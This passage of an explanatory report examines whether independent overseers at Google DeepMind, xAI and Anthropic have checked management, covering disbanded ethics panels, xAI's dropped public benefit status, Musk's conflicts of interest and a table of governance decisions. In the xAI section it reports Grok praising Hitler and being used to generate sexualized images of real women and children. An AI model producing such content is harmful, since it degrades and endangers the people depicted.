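DeepMind briefly had more independent overseers in its health business. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid reviewers, who commissioned their own legal and security advice and published critical reports. Google moved the health business into a new division in late 2018, and the panel closed. Working unpaid had helped make the reviewers independent of DeepMind, but it didn't protect the panel from a reorganization.

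Google tried again in March 2019, with an eight-person external council to advise on the ethics of its AI. The council could only make recommendations. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, who ran the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met, saying it "can't function as we wanted". Little money was at stake, so this case is better evidence of how Google chose the members than of commercial pressure.

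Employees had changed a more expensive decision the year before, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, without needing approval from any outside body.

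Google DeepMind now has internal safety councils made up of employees. They may be conscientious and very knowledgeable, but their careers, and usually part of their pay, depend on Alphabet. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, about three weeks before it published a safety report on it. Waiting for the report would have delayed the release modestly, and if any of the councils asked for that delay, Google didn't grant it.

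### xAI and Elon Musk's other companies

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023. An early filing listed him as xAI's only director and Jared Birchall, who manages his family's money, as its secretary. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024 without announcing it. In May 2024, Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its public mission.

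The change may have pleased investors, since xAI raised $6 billion that month, but it probably made little practical difference. PBC status leaves enforcement mainly to shareholders, and Musk was the dominant shareholder. The status would have mattered more if xAI had also had an independent board willing to use it.

Musk's other companies created further conflicts of interest:

- In 2024 CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of chips that it had reserved for Tesla, the car company he runs. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them. Some Tesla shareholders sued him over his decision to start a competing AI business.
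- In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, so he was on both sides of the deal.
- In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI.
- In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

At those values, xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company:

$250 billion ÷ ($1,000 billion + $250 billion) = 20 percent

If xAI was worth less than $250 billion, they got too much at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders. Like Sam Altman's stake in Helion, this concerns fair prices, not a safety decision.

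xAI's handling of its chatbot, Grok, is more relevant to safety. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI released its next major model, Grok 4, the following day. In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying customers and then blocked more of these requests, after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation. Governments applied the visible pressure, and no director or safety committee at xAI publicly called for the service to stop.

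Musk may have opposed a pause because he worried about lost revenue, or because he strongly objects to what he sees as censorship. His financial interest alone doesn't show which. In either case, xAI had no overseer who could have overruled him.

Joining SpaceX didn't give xAI independent oversight. SpaceX gave Musk extra votes before its listing in June 2026, so a director who wanted to delay a Grok model would have to oppose Musk, who runs the company and controls who sits on its board. The same directors also oversee rockets and satellites, which leaves them less time for AI. SpaceX's shareholders may learn more about xAI's finances than they did before the listing, but they have no more power over its models.

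### Whether an overseer has overruled management

No trustee, committee or council at these three companies has publicly overruled management at a large financial cost.

| Decision | Who decided, on public evidence | Known role of the overseer | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | management and the board | the trust had a right to be consulted | none, and it avoids the cost of a future pause |
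| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | management | none known | a contract worth up to $200 million and possibly billions more |
| Anthropic limits Mythos, 2026 | management | trustees reportedly encouraged it | perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Anthropic creates the founders' voting share, 2026 | the company and its shareholders | unknown | none, but the trust loses some control over one seat |
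| Google refuses DeepMind autonomy, 2021 | Google | none known | none |
| xAI drops its PBC status, 2024 | xAI and its owners | no separate overseer | none |

Anthropic's trustees might have stopped a risky plan in private. They attend board meetings, and if managers gave up such a plan after talking with them, outsiders would see only a cautious company. Managers could also decide not to propose a risky plan because they might lose the argument with the trustees. This is much less plausible at Google DeepMind and xAI, because no comparable group attends the meetings.

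Managers who owned a lot of stock made Anthropic's two most expensive decisions, which suggests that financial ties don't explain everything. The trust has therefore not yet had to show publicly what it would do if those managers put their financial interests first.
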